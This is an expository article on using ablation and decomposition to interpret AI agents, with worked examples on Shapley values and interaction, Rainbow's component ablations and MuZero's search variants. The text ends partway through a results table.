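# Decomposition and Ablation in the Interpretability of AI Agents

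## Components, functions and ablation in AI agents

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model with access to a web browser and an instruction to book a flight. Ablation means removing a component from an agent and measuring how the agent's performance changes. The word comes from surgery and from experiments on animal brains, in which a physiologist destroys a small region and records which abilities disappear. In AI research, engineers mostly use ablation to learn which parts of a design are worth keeping, but people also treat the results as evidence about how an agent works. If an agent can no longer navigate after a part is removed, that part was presumably involved in navigation.

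When a part is removed, an agent's score can fall for reasons that have little to do with that part's job, or stay the same because another part took over. If an agent stops working whenever any part is missing, every ablation gives the same result, so ablation is only informative about agents that keep running, however badly, without a part.

### A small agent and what counts as a part of it

For example, an agent might have the task of leaving a maze. At each step, it receives an observation of which neighboring squares are open and which direction it is facing. It then chooses a move using its policy, a rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. The agent moves to a new square and receives a reward of 1 if that square is the exit and 0 otherwise.

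Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal version. The environment is in some state $s$ (here the whole layout of the maze plus the agent's position), and the quantity to maximise is the return, the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards under the policy $\pi$. A discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 usually shrinks each reward according to how late it comes:

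$$G(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the exit on the tenth move is worth about 0.39 and reaching it on the twentieth about 0.14, so an agent that maximises return will take short routes even without being told to hurry. The maze agent also never sees the state, and many squares in a maze look alike from the inside. Mohan and colleagues note that in this kind of problem the agent has to keep some belief about where it is. A designer might give it a memory for this purpose.

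A component here is any part of an agent that someone can single out and remove. This definition is deliberately loose. It includes parts of the training recipe, such as the reward, the learning objective, or the value function (a running estimate of the return to expect from each situation). It also includes modules that a designer added, like the memory just mentioned or a planner that tries out routes on an internal model of the maze before the agent moves. Parts of the trained network are components too; *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, mentions neurons, layers and blocks. For language model agents, components include parts of the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model that make it an agent.

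These kinds of components don't correspond to one another. A rule for choosing which past experiences to train on again exists only during training, so the finished agent has no matching part to disable. The 212th unit in a hidden layer can be identified only within one trained network. If a new network is trained with one unit fewer, another unit, or a dozen units together, will probably do what the 212th did.

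A component's function is what it contributes to the agent's behaviour, which is different from how far the score falls without it. Suppose that removing either the maze agent's memory or the connection that delivers its observations reduces the number of mazes it solves from 60 to none. The score falls equally in both cases, but the functions differ because the memory carries information from earlier steps to later ones, while the connection supplies that information. An ablation measures the fall in score, and inferring the function from it requires further argument, usually supported by other observations, such as which mazes fail, at which step, and in what way.

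### Features that can be told apart without being apart

A natural way to decompose an agent is to list what any agent must have and then look for the part that provides each item. One sensible list has four items: goals, which the agent acts to achieve; implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world; situational awareness, an understanding of the circumstances relevant to its goals; and planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that further those goals in those circumstances. For the maze agent, these are reaching the exit, the available moves, some understanding of where it is, and the ability to choose a route.

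Some agents keep these features in separate parts. A driver with a navigation app supplies the goal and the steering, while the app supplies the location and the route. Many language model agents receive their goal as a written sentence in a prompt, which anyone can read, delete or replace. But an agent need not be built this way. The maze agent could be a single network, trained from observation straight through to action, that has learned a strong tendency to move towards the outer squares. This tendency would serve as a goal (get out), a piece of knowledge (exits lie on the edge) and a crude plan (head outwards), and there might be no way to cut the weights that removes one and leaves the other two. An agent can have all four features, in the sense that it would fail without them, without having a separate part for each.

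Even when a designer separates an agent's components cleanly, their functions can depend heavily on one another. An agent that looks down a side passage before committing to a route is using planning to improve its awareness, and where it looks depends on its goal. An agent's behaviour may therefore be correctly described as planning even if it contains no planner, and a component labelled "planner" may do something other than plan. Empirical tests are needed to find out which is true of a given agent.

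### Three kinds of ablation

Researchers call three kinds of experiment ablation. In a training ablation, they train a new agent from scratch without a component and compare it with the full agent. The result is evidence about whether an agent could learn the task without that component. In a lesion, a term borrowed from the study of injured brains, they disable a component of a trained agent without retraining it. This shows whether that particular agent relies on the component. In a configuration ablation, which applies to language model agents, they switch parts of the scaffold on or off while keeping the model's weights fixed. This shows whether that model benefits from those parts.

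Removing a component before training and removing it from the trained agent need not give the same answer. Suppose most of the mazes can be solved by keeping one hand on the wall, which needs no memory. An agent trained without a memory might learn to do this and score nearly as much as the full agent, so the training ablation suggests that memory hardly matters. The full agent never had any reason to learn wall-following, so it wanders in circles when its memory is lesioned. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported either one as "the importance of memory" would mislead. The opposite pattern is just as easy to produce. Some training methods use a value function to evaluate the policy's actions during learning and don't use it afterwards. Removing it before training may ruin learning, while deleting it from the trained agent doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

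Statisticians draw the same distinction for the input variables of prediction models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" for a single fitted model as its error after a variable's values are scrambled, so that they carry no information, divided by its original error. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Some models do better with the variable scrambled, which gives a ratio below 1, so a part can affect behaviour without improving it. Model reliance corresponds to the lesion question, and the counterpart of the training ablation is "algorithm reliance", which *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020) describes as rerunning the whole fitting procedure on different subsets of the variables and comparing the resulting models.

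The credit default swap paper also explains why single-model results are unstable. Several models can fit the same data equally well while working quite differently, so how much one of them relies on a variable depends partly on which model the fitting procedure happened to find. One remedy is to report the range of reliance values across all the models in a class that perform well enough. For agents, this would mean training many of them, lesioning the same component in each and publishing the spread, since a lesion result from one agent describes only that agent.

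A configuration ablation requires deciding what "off" means. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided a language model agent into four scaffold modules. Planning breaks an instruction into subtasks, reasoning works out what to do next given the latest observation, action turns this into a concrete operation, and reflection reviews what went wrong. An agent with no action module can't do anything, so the experimenters filled each "off" slot with a small default model, Llama3-8b-instruct. Turning a module "on" meant swapping in the model under test, which gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations without changing any weights. Each module's gain is measured against Llama3-8b-instruct in the same role, so a gain of zero for planning would not show that the agent could do without a planning step.

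### How much does understanding depend on parts?

A decomposition is a division of a system into parts, with an account of what each part does and how the parts combine. Components are separable if each one's function can be stated and tested largely without reference to the others. The claim under examination is that an agent can be understood only if it can be divided into separable components. This is the strongest of at least three versions that people hold. A weaker version is that decomposition helps, and the weakest is that it is one route to understanding among several, with no special standing.

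Most published statements are the middle version. Mohan and colleagues write that giving an agent's learning process knowledge of how a problem decomposes can improve interpretability, safety and generalisation, and reduce the amount of experience the agent needs. Yang and colleagues state in their introduction that modular frameworks improve the interpretability of language model agents. This claim motivates their work, but their experiments measure task success and don't test it.

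Whether the strong version is true depends heavily on what one means by understanding. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers were calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several notions of it. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, each branching point might correspond to a plain description such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A tree with ten thousand such branching points would still be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it in reasonable time. Lipton was writing about prediction models and set reinforcement learning aside, but Mohan and colleagues adopt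 his definitions for agents.

Later papers changed these definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), another survey, nests them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. If that were right, the strong thesis would hold by definition for everyone who takes understanding to mean simulation. But it doesn't follow from Lipton's wording. A person can correctly compute the output of a five-neuron network by hand without knowing what any single weight is for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also adds a requirement to Lipton's definition, that the components be open to *independent* analysis. This is close to separability as defined above, and many systems whose parts can each be explained would fail it, because the explanation of one part refers to others.

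Lipton warned against accepting decomposability blindly. His example, which applies to ablation with little change, shows that the meaning of a part depends on which other parts are present. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a weight seems to show how strongly its input is associated with the outcome. But the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

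Lipton also described explanations that don't break the model into parts, such as a sentence in ordinary language, a map of the pixels that most affect an output, or a list of similar past cases. People rely on explanations like these to understand one another, since they can't inspect each other's neurons. But such an explanation can be plausible and wrong. Lipton mentions a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another, trained on the remarks of human players, describes the strategy in words. Nothing guarantees that the description matches how the first model chose its actions. Still, if explanations of this kind can sometimes be faithful, the strong thesis is doubtful.

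### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The best argument for the strong version is much older than modern neural networks. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that complex systems as different as molecules, firms and economies tend to consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and weakly with the parts of other subsystems. He called such systems nearly decomposable and explained the idea with a building.

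Suppose a building's outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out but the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ at a rate $r_{ij}$ per degree of difference between them. In a table of these rates with cubicles of the same room side by side, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$.

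In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature within each room of the building has settled, one thermometer per room is enough, and thermometers in the cubicles add no information. Similarly, if the maze agent's memory and planner are nearly decomposable, we can understand the planner by knowing that it receives a map from the memory, without knowing how the memory stores that map.

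How many systems qualify depends on how small $\varepsilon$ has to be, and Simon acknowledged exceptions. In his account of an economy, household consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors, so the economy does not divide neatly into blocks. An agent whose modules all read from and write to a shared memory would have much the same problem.

Near-decomposability is a claim about the strength of connections. It overlaps with the idea of a module in a network, which is a group of units that has its own function and whose members are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. Dense connections inside a group make it a candidate module, but we can't tell from connection strengths whether it has its own function.

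Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why complex systems tend to be hierarchical. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts. One must assemble each watch without interruption, because an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he stops to answer the phone. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the current subassembly. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the watchmaker without subassemblies needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. On this view, evolution favours hierarchies because they are the complex forms that had time to evolve. It isn't clear that the argument applies to neural networks. Training usually adjusts all the weights together, and a half-trained network doesn't lose its progress between steps, so stable subassemblies offer no comparable advantage. Trained networks may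 be nearly decomposable for some other reason.

Simon then argued that people can describe a nearly decomposable system without tracking every pair of elementary parts, because its subsystems interact only in aggregate. Complex systems without this structure might largely escape observation and understanding, because analysing them would exceed human memory and computation. This is close to the strong thesis, but Simon left it partly open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or whether it looks hierarchical because they overlook everything else in it. In the blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013), a critic writing about social science finds this picture significantly incomplete next to newer work on complex adaptive systems, which relies on computational models of social processes. That criticism raises the same dispute, now over whether people understand a system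 once a simulation reproduces its behaviour.

### Measuring interaction: two agents with a memory and a planner

Heat flow has an obvious measure of how strongly two parts interact. For an agent's components, the usual substitute is performance, so the question is how much one component's effect on performance depends on whether another is present. An invented example shows why the standard numbers can fail to capture this dependence.

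Two agents each have a memory M and a planner P, and each attempts 100 mazes, 40 of which are too hard for it even with both components. The redundant agent has been through each maze once before and can always see a map. It can solve the other 60 mazes with memory alone, by retracing its old route, or with the planner alone, by finding a route on the map. The cooperative agent has never been through the mazes and sees the map only at the start. Its memory has to store the map while its planner works out a route, so it solves no mazes with only one of them. With both components removed, each agent solves no mazes.

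Most people would ablate these agents by removing one part at a time. Removing either the memory or the planner from the redundant agent doesn't lower its score, so neither part appears to do anything. Removing either one from the cooperative agent lowers its score by 60. If each loss is taken as that part's share of the performance, the shares add up to 120, but the agent's full score is only 60.

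The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members, is meant to repair this. It is a component's marginal contribution to performance, averaged over all orders in which the components could be added. Yang and colleagues use it for their four modules in this form:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

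Here $N$ is the set of all components, $S$ is any subset that leaves out component $i$, and $v(S)$ is the agent's score with only the components in $S$ active. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two components there are only two orders, so each bracket gets a weight of one half. For the memory of the redundant agent:

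$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 60) = 30$$

And for the memory of the cooperative agent:

$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 0) = 30$$

The planner's share is also 30 in both agents. The shares now add up to 60, as they should, but they are identical for two agents that work in opposite ways.

What separates them is the interaction, the difference between the joint effect of two components and the sum of their separate effects:

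$$I_{MP} = v(\{M,P\}) - v(\{M\}) - v(\{P\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

| | Redundant agent | Cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Score with M only | 60 | 0 |
| Score with P only | 60 | 0 |
| Score with both | 60 | 60 |
| Loss on removing M | 0 | 60 |
| Loss on removing P | 0 | 60 |
| Shapley value of M | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of P | 30 | 30 |
| Interaction | −60 | +60 |

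With more than two components, the same difference has to be averaged over the possible sets of other components present. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the general formula, which reduces to the one above for a pair, and interprets a positive value as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) credits the index to Murofushi and Soneda (1993) and Grabisch (1997), and *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) adds that Grabisch and Roubens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999. The sign flips if the index is calculated from losses in performance, which can mislead readers of ablation studies. Removing both parts of the redundant agent lowers performance by 60, while removing either one alone has no effect, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 60 and redundancy appears as a positive value.

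Removing the memory or the planner alone gives different results in the two agents, but these single removals are not enough to identify the redundant agent. A loss of 0 from each removal also fits an agent that needs neither part and solves 60 mazes without them. Only removing both parts together distinguishes that agent from the redundant one.

*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out that the interaction is synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose an agent attempts 50 mazes where memory and the planner are redundant and 50 where they must work together, and it can solve 60 per cent of each kind. It solves 30 with memory alone, 30 with the planner alone, 60 with both and none with neither. The interaction is zero, and the four scores are the same as those of an agent whose memory solves 30 mazes and whose planner independently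 solves 30 others. Telling the two agents apart requires checking which mazes each configuration solved.

The number of configurations doubles with each added component, so testing every combination of ten components takes 1,024 configurations. In a training ablation, each of these is a new agent trained from scratch. A laboratory with ten components and an ordinary budget is likely to train only eleven agents, the full one and ten with a single component missing, but it can't tell from those eleven scores whether any two components can substitute for each other.

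## Retraining an agent without one component: the Rainbow game player

Rainbow, an agent that learns to play Atari video games, is probably the best-known subject of a training ablation. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (*Rainbow*, 2017) added six published improvements to an earlier agent and trained the result. They then trained six more agents, each missing a different improvement.

### Deep Q-learning and its six extensions

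The earlier agent is a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its neural network takes recent screen images as input and outputs a number $q(s,a)$ for every possible action $a$ in situation $s$, an estimate of the return from taking that action and playing well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it acts at random, so that it keeps exploring. A memory holds its last million steps. The training procedure draws steps from this memory at random and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

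$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed the action and $s'$ is the next situation. The weights $\bar\theta$ are an older copy of $\theta$, which the procedure refreshes only now and then so that the target doesn't move with every update.

Hessel and colleagues chose six extensions that address different weaknesses of this method. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation, which occurs because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. It picks the next action with the current weights and takes that action's value from the older copy. Prioritised replay speeds up learning by replaying badly predicted steps more often. A dueling network estimates how good a situation is separately from how much better each action is than the average, which helps it generalise across actions. Multi-step learning adds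 up the actual rewards of several steps (three in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier situations sooner. Distributional learning estimates the probability of each of 51 possible returns, whereas DQN estimates only the average return. Noisy Nets add random noise to the network's weights to make the agent explore, and the network can learn to ignore this noise sooner in some situations than in others.

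### Removing one extension at a time

The agents learned 57 games, each from scratch, and a full run of 200 million frames took about ten days on one graphics processor (GPU). Scores on each game were scaled so that random play was 0% and a human expert was 100%. Hessel and colleagues mainly used the median across games, because a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. They also counted the games on which an agent passed thresholds from 20% to 500%, and compared the area under the learning curve on each game, which increases with both learning speed and final score.

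The full agent reached a median score of 223%, against 79% for DQN. The paper shows the losses from the six removals in curves and bar charts but does not give a median score for each ablated agent, so the losses are easier to rank than to measure.

| Extension removed | What took its place | Effect on the median | Differences between games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Uniform random sampling | Large drop, especially early | Almost all games got worse |
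| Multi-step learning | One-step targets | Large drop, early and at the end | Almost all games got worse |
| Distributional learning | A single average | None for 40 million frames, then a growing gap | Losses mostly on games near or above human level |
| Noisy Nets | Random actions with probability $\epsilon$ | Moderate drop | Large losses on several games, small gains on others |
| Dueling network | An undivided network | No significant difference | Perhaps losses on the strongest games and gains on some weak ones |
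| Double Q-learning | The ordinary maximum | Little difference | Losses on some games, gains on others |

The full agent did better than both the agent without prioritised replay and the agent without multi-step learning on 53 of the 57 games. Removing any one of the components in the bottom three rows of the table helped on some games, which the median does not show. In their discussion, Hessel and colleagues say that all but one of the components gave clear benefits. That seems generous, since they also report that neither dueling nor double Q-learning made much difference to the median.

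As the second column shows, the agent without Noisy Nets went back to DQN's way of exploring, so the drop measures how much better Noisy Nets are than occasional random actions. An agent with no exploration at all would presumably have done far worse. Removing distributional learning also changes prioritised replay, which in Rainbow uses the error in the predicted distribution to decide which steps to replay. Without a distribution, it has to use some other error.

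### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking shows how much each extension adds to an agent that already has the other five, not what the extension does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, interprets Rainbow as a diagnosis in which different improvements repair different failures, with double Q-learning repairing overestimation. People did invent double Q-learning for that purpose, but this explanation doesn't fit what happened in Rainbow.

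Hessel and colleagues compared their agents' predictions with the returns the agents actually collected. The distributional component can represent only returns between −10 and +10, and the actual returns were often higher than 10. The agents therefore underestimated their returns, even without double Q-learning. The researchers suggest that the cap at 10 counteracts overestimation, and that double Q-learning might matter more if the range were wider. If they are right, distributional learning incidentally reduced the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct, so the two components are partly redundant. Testing this would require widening the range or removing both components together, and none of the six ablations did either.

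*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six newer improvements to Rainbow and removed double Q-learning. One of the six replaces the maximum over next actions in the target with an average weighted by the agent's own policy. Double Q-learning corrects an error caused by that maximum, so it was no longer needed.

The ablation also doesn't show how a trained network uses an extension. Prioritised replay, multi-step learning and double Q-learning are used only during training, but the dueling network is part of the finished player, and disabling part of it after training would have a very different effect from retraining without it. In a trained Rainbow network, only the stream that estimates each action's advantage distinguishes between actions. Setting its output to zero would give every action the same value, so the agent could not choose between them. Yet training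 an agent without the dueling design made no significant difference to the median score, because an undivided network can also learn to compare actions.

### Adding components as well as removing them

A component's rank can depend on whether researchers add it to a simple agent or remove it from a complex one. The baseline scores in *Rainbow* suggest this. DQN with double Q-learning had a median score of 117%. Adding prioritised replay to that agent raised the median to 140%, while adding the dueling network instead raised it to 151%. Dueling therefore helped more than prioritised replay, but when each was removed from Rainbow, prioritised replay ranked at the top and dueling near the bottom. The comparison is rough because the baseline scores come from separate publications. Also, under a second test procedure, which started games from positions that human players had reached, prioritised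 replay helped the simpler agent more than dueling did.

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) added each of the six extensions to DQN on its own and removed each one from Rainbow. They used tasks small enough to repeat many times. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or rocking a car back and forth until it can climb a hill. The other five were MinAtar games, which are miniature versions of Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid.

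They also concluded that combining all six components made the best general agent. The main difference from the original results was in distributional learning, which had ranked third on Atari. Adding it alone to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, as on Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and the miniature Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the agent, as on MountainCar and the miniature Seaquest. But on LunarLander, a landing task, agents seemed to need it to do well. Noisy Nets tended to help on Acrobot and MountainCar, where useful rewards are rare and exploration is hard.

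Obando-Ceron and Castro also found a clear interaction between the loss function and the optimiser, two choices that most ablations leave fixed. DQN is usually trained with the Huber loss, which gives less weight to large errors than the squared error does. They compared the two losses on 60 Atari games under two optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. Under RMSProp, the original DQN's optimiser, the Huber loss tended to do better. But the squared error with Adam, a newer optimiser, did far better than the Huber loss with RMSProp. Varying only the loss under RMSProp would have favoured the Huber loss and missed the better combination.

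### A quarter of a million agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, probably used the method at its largest scale. They listed more than 50 design choices, from the learning objective to the initial weights, and trained over 250,000 agents to control five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. These agents learn a policy directly from recent experience, whereas DQN learns from a long memory of past experience.

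The researchers sorted the choices into eight groups whose members they expected to interact, such as everything to do with network architecture. In each experiment, they sampled the choices in one group at random and kept the rest at settings known to work well. They varied related choices together, rather than removing one component at a time, because changing one choice while holding related ones fixed can give misleading results. They didn't sample all the choices at random because a single bad setting can stop an agent from learning, and with 50 random settings nearly every agent has one. They included the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, in every group because it probably interacts with everything.

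They trained each sampled configuration three times with different random seeds and kept the median score. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores among configurations that used it, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices. They also checked which options were unusually common among the best 5% of configurations. Both measures show how well an option can perform alongside suitable other choices, which a single removal can't show. They don't detect interactions between choices in different groups, except those involving the learning rate.

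The untrained policy had a surprisingly large effect. Making the initial weights of its last layer smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the agent observes, improved the humanoid's performance by 66%. Rescaling the targets of the value function was crucial for two of the bodies but significantly hurt performance on a third. Despite the size of their experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues write that they are not sure why the scale of the targets matters so much, though they suspect that it changes how quickly the value function learns.

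### Cost, chance, tuning and retraining

The most obvious obstacle to a full training ablation is the computing time it requires. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours, based on five runs of a single agent on each of 57 games, at five days per run. At the same rate, the full agent and its six ablations would take about 239,000 GPU-hours, and all $2^6 = 64$ combinations of the extensions would take about 2.2 million, or 250 years on one GPU. Without results for these combinations, nobody can calculate Shapley values or most of the interactions. Training has since become faster. Clark and colleagues train their agent on an Atari game in under 12 hours on a desktop computer.

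Training each variant several times takes more compute. Two runs of the same design differ because each starts from different random weights and explores differently, and this variation can be larger than the effect of a component. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran each variant ten times on the control problems and found the results inconclusive. They needed 100 runs to get tight estimates. On the full Atari set, 100 runs of one variant would take about 78 GPU-years, so small differences like those for dueling and double Q-learning are hard to trust.

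The settings also usually favour the full agent. Hessel and colleagues tuned Rainbow by hand, one setting at a time, and used the same learning rate for all of its variants. An agent without prioritised replay might have learned better with another rate, in which case some of its drop in performance comes from unsuitable settings. Researchers typically inherit such settings from earlier methods or tune them for the method they are proposing, according to *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024). Tuning every ablated agent separately would be fairer, and Obando-Ceron and Castro did search over learning rates for each of theirs, but this further multiplies the computation required.

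The last difficulty, which more computing power wouldn't solve, is that a retrained agent may have learned a substitute for the missing component, as the maze agent without a memory did when it followed walls. Scores alone can't show whether this has happened. Clark and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their ablated agents on seven measures of the policy and the network, including the gap in value between the best action and the alternatives, the effect of noise in the observations, and the share of neurons that had become inactive. Such measures can show that two agents with similar scores differ internally, but they don't describe the strategy each agent has learned.

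### Do rankings survive a change of budget?

Ablation can understate a component's value if training is too short. In the original experiment, the agent without distributional learning did as well as the full Rainbow for the first 40 million frames. If training had stopped there, distributional learning would have seemed to add nothing, though it turned out to be the third most valuable extension.

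Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared DQN variants after 200 million frames and after 100,000 interactions with the game, about a five-hundredth as much experience. With plenty of data, the distributional agents did best. With little data, the dueling agent's median score was 23% of human performance, compared with 9% for a distributional agent of the kind used in Rainbow and 5% for plain DQN. On the mean, however, the dueling agent came slightly behind both the distributional agent and double Q-learning.

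These results come from adding extensions to DQN, so they don't show what removing dueling from Rainbow would do at the smaller budget. The settings may also have favored the dueling network, because Korkmaz took them from an earlier low-data method built on it.

Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason to expect reversals. In a simplified setting where value estimates are linear in $d$ features, the best achievable regret (the total reward lost while learning over $K$ episodes) grows roughly as

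$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

where $I$ measures how badly the features fit the problem. The first term is the cost of learning many parameters, and the second is the lasting cost of a poor fit. Take a rich model with $d = 10$ and $I = 0.001$ and a crude one with $d = 4$ and $I = 0.05$. After 400 episodes the formula gives about 201 for the rich model and 120 for the crude one. After a million episodes it gives about 13,000 and 104,000, so the order has reversed. Deep networks aren't linear models, so this shows that reversals can happen and leaves open whether it explains the ones on Atari.

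A similar problem arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to train language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training choices, mostly on mathematics problems, and found that methods that look better with little computing power can be worse with a lot. Their budget is computing time rather than fresh data, since training goes over the same problems repeatedly. They fitted each run with a curve for the success rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$:

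$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Some choices changed the ceiling, such as more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as the method of normalising rewards, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

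This distinction means that the measured effect of removing a component can depend on the training budget. Suppose that $R_0 = 0.2$, $A = 0.6$ and $B = 1$, and that removing a component doubles $C_{\text{mid}}$ from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours without moving the ceiling. The removal lowers performance by almost 7 percentage points after 2,000 GPU-hours but by only 0.4 points after 100,000. A researcher who ran the ablation at the smaller budget would rank the component highly, but would have reason to discard it after running the ablation at the larger one. Khatri and colleagues therefore ran their own leave-one-out experiments for 16,000 GPU-hours each, fitting the curve to the first half of a run and checking its prediction against the second half.

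## Removing and reassigning a planner: experiments on MuZero

MuZero is a game-playing agent that, unlike Rainbow, looks ahead before it moves. It tries out possible continuations on a model of the game learned from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero received no rules beyond the legal moves in the current position, but it matched AlphaZero, an earlier agent that has the full rules, at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). On Atari, a version that learned from the same 200 million frames per game as Rainbow reached more than three times Rainbow's median score.

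MuZero uses its planner for several purposes, so an experimenter can stop using it for one and keep it for the others.

### How MuZero plans and learns

A representation function turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. These two functions make up the learned model. From any hidden state, a policy network computes a probability for each action, and a value network estimates the return from that state onwards.

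The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses all of these parts. It starts from the current hidden state and grows a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation works its way down the tree, and at every state $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that action, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times simulations have taken it, and $c$ is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function computes the state that follows and the value network evaluates it. The simulation adds this state to the tree and updates the averages on the path back to the top. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, the agent picks its real move at random, with higher odds for moves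 the simulations took more often.

Suppose that 16 simulations have taken one move 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and another move once, with a value of 0.3. If the policy network gives these moves probabilities of 0.69 and 0.30, the formula scores them at about 0.72 and 1.05, so the next simulation takes the second move despite its lower average value. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 scores only 0.05, so the search may never try it, however good it is.

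Training takes stretches of past games and runs the model through the next five actions the agent took. It then adjusts all the networks together so that the predicted rewards match the actual ones and the policy network's probabilities match the share of simulations that went to each move. The value estimates should match the final result in board games, and in Atari the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. Training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a screen or a board.

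MuZero therefore uses search in three ways. During training, search chooses the moves, which determine what experience the agent learns from, and produces the targets that the policy and value networks learn to match. At test time, it chooses the moves that are scored.

### Confining the search to some of its uses

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained variants of MuZero that use search for only some of these purposes on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small version of Ms. Pacman with a new maze each time. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that a wrong push can make unsolvable. The other tasks were Go on a 9 by 9 board and the control of three simulated bodies, which were the jointed pendulum of Acrobot, a running cheetah and a standing humanoid.

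The "One-Step" variant looks only one move ahead to compute its targets and picks all its moves directly from the policy network. "Learn" uses the full search only to compute targets, "Data" uses it only to choose moves during training, and "Learn+Data" uses it for both, but not at test time. On a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100, One-Step had a median score of 46.7 across the tasks. The table gives the other variants' scores, and its last column shows how many points the full agent gains over Learn+Data by also searching at test time.

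| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Gain from search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9 by 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
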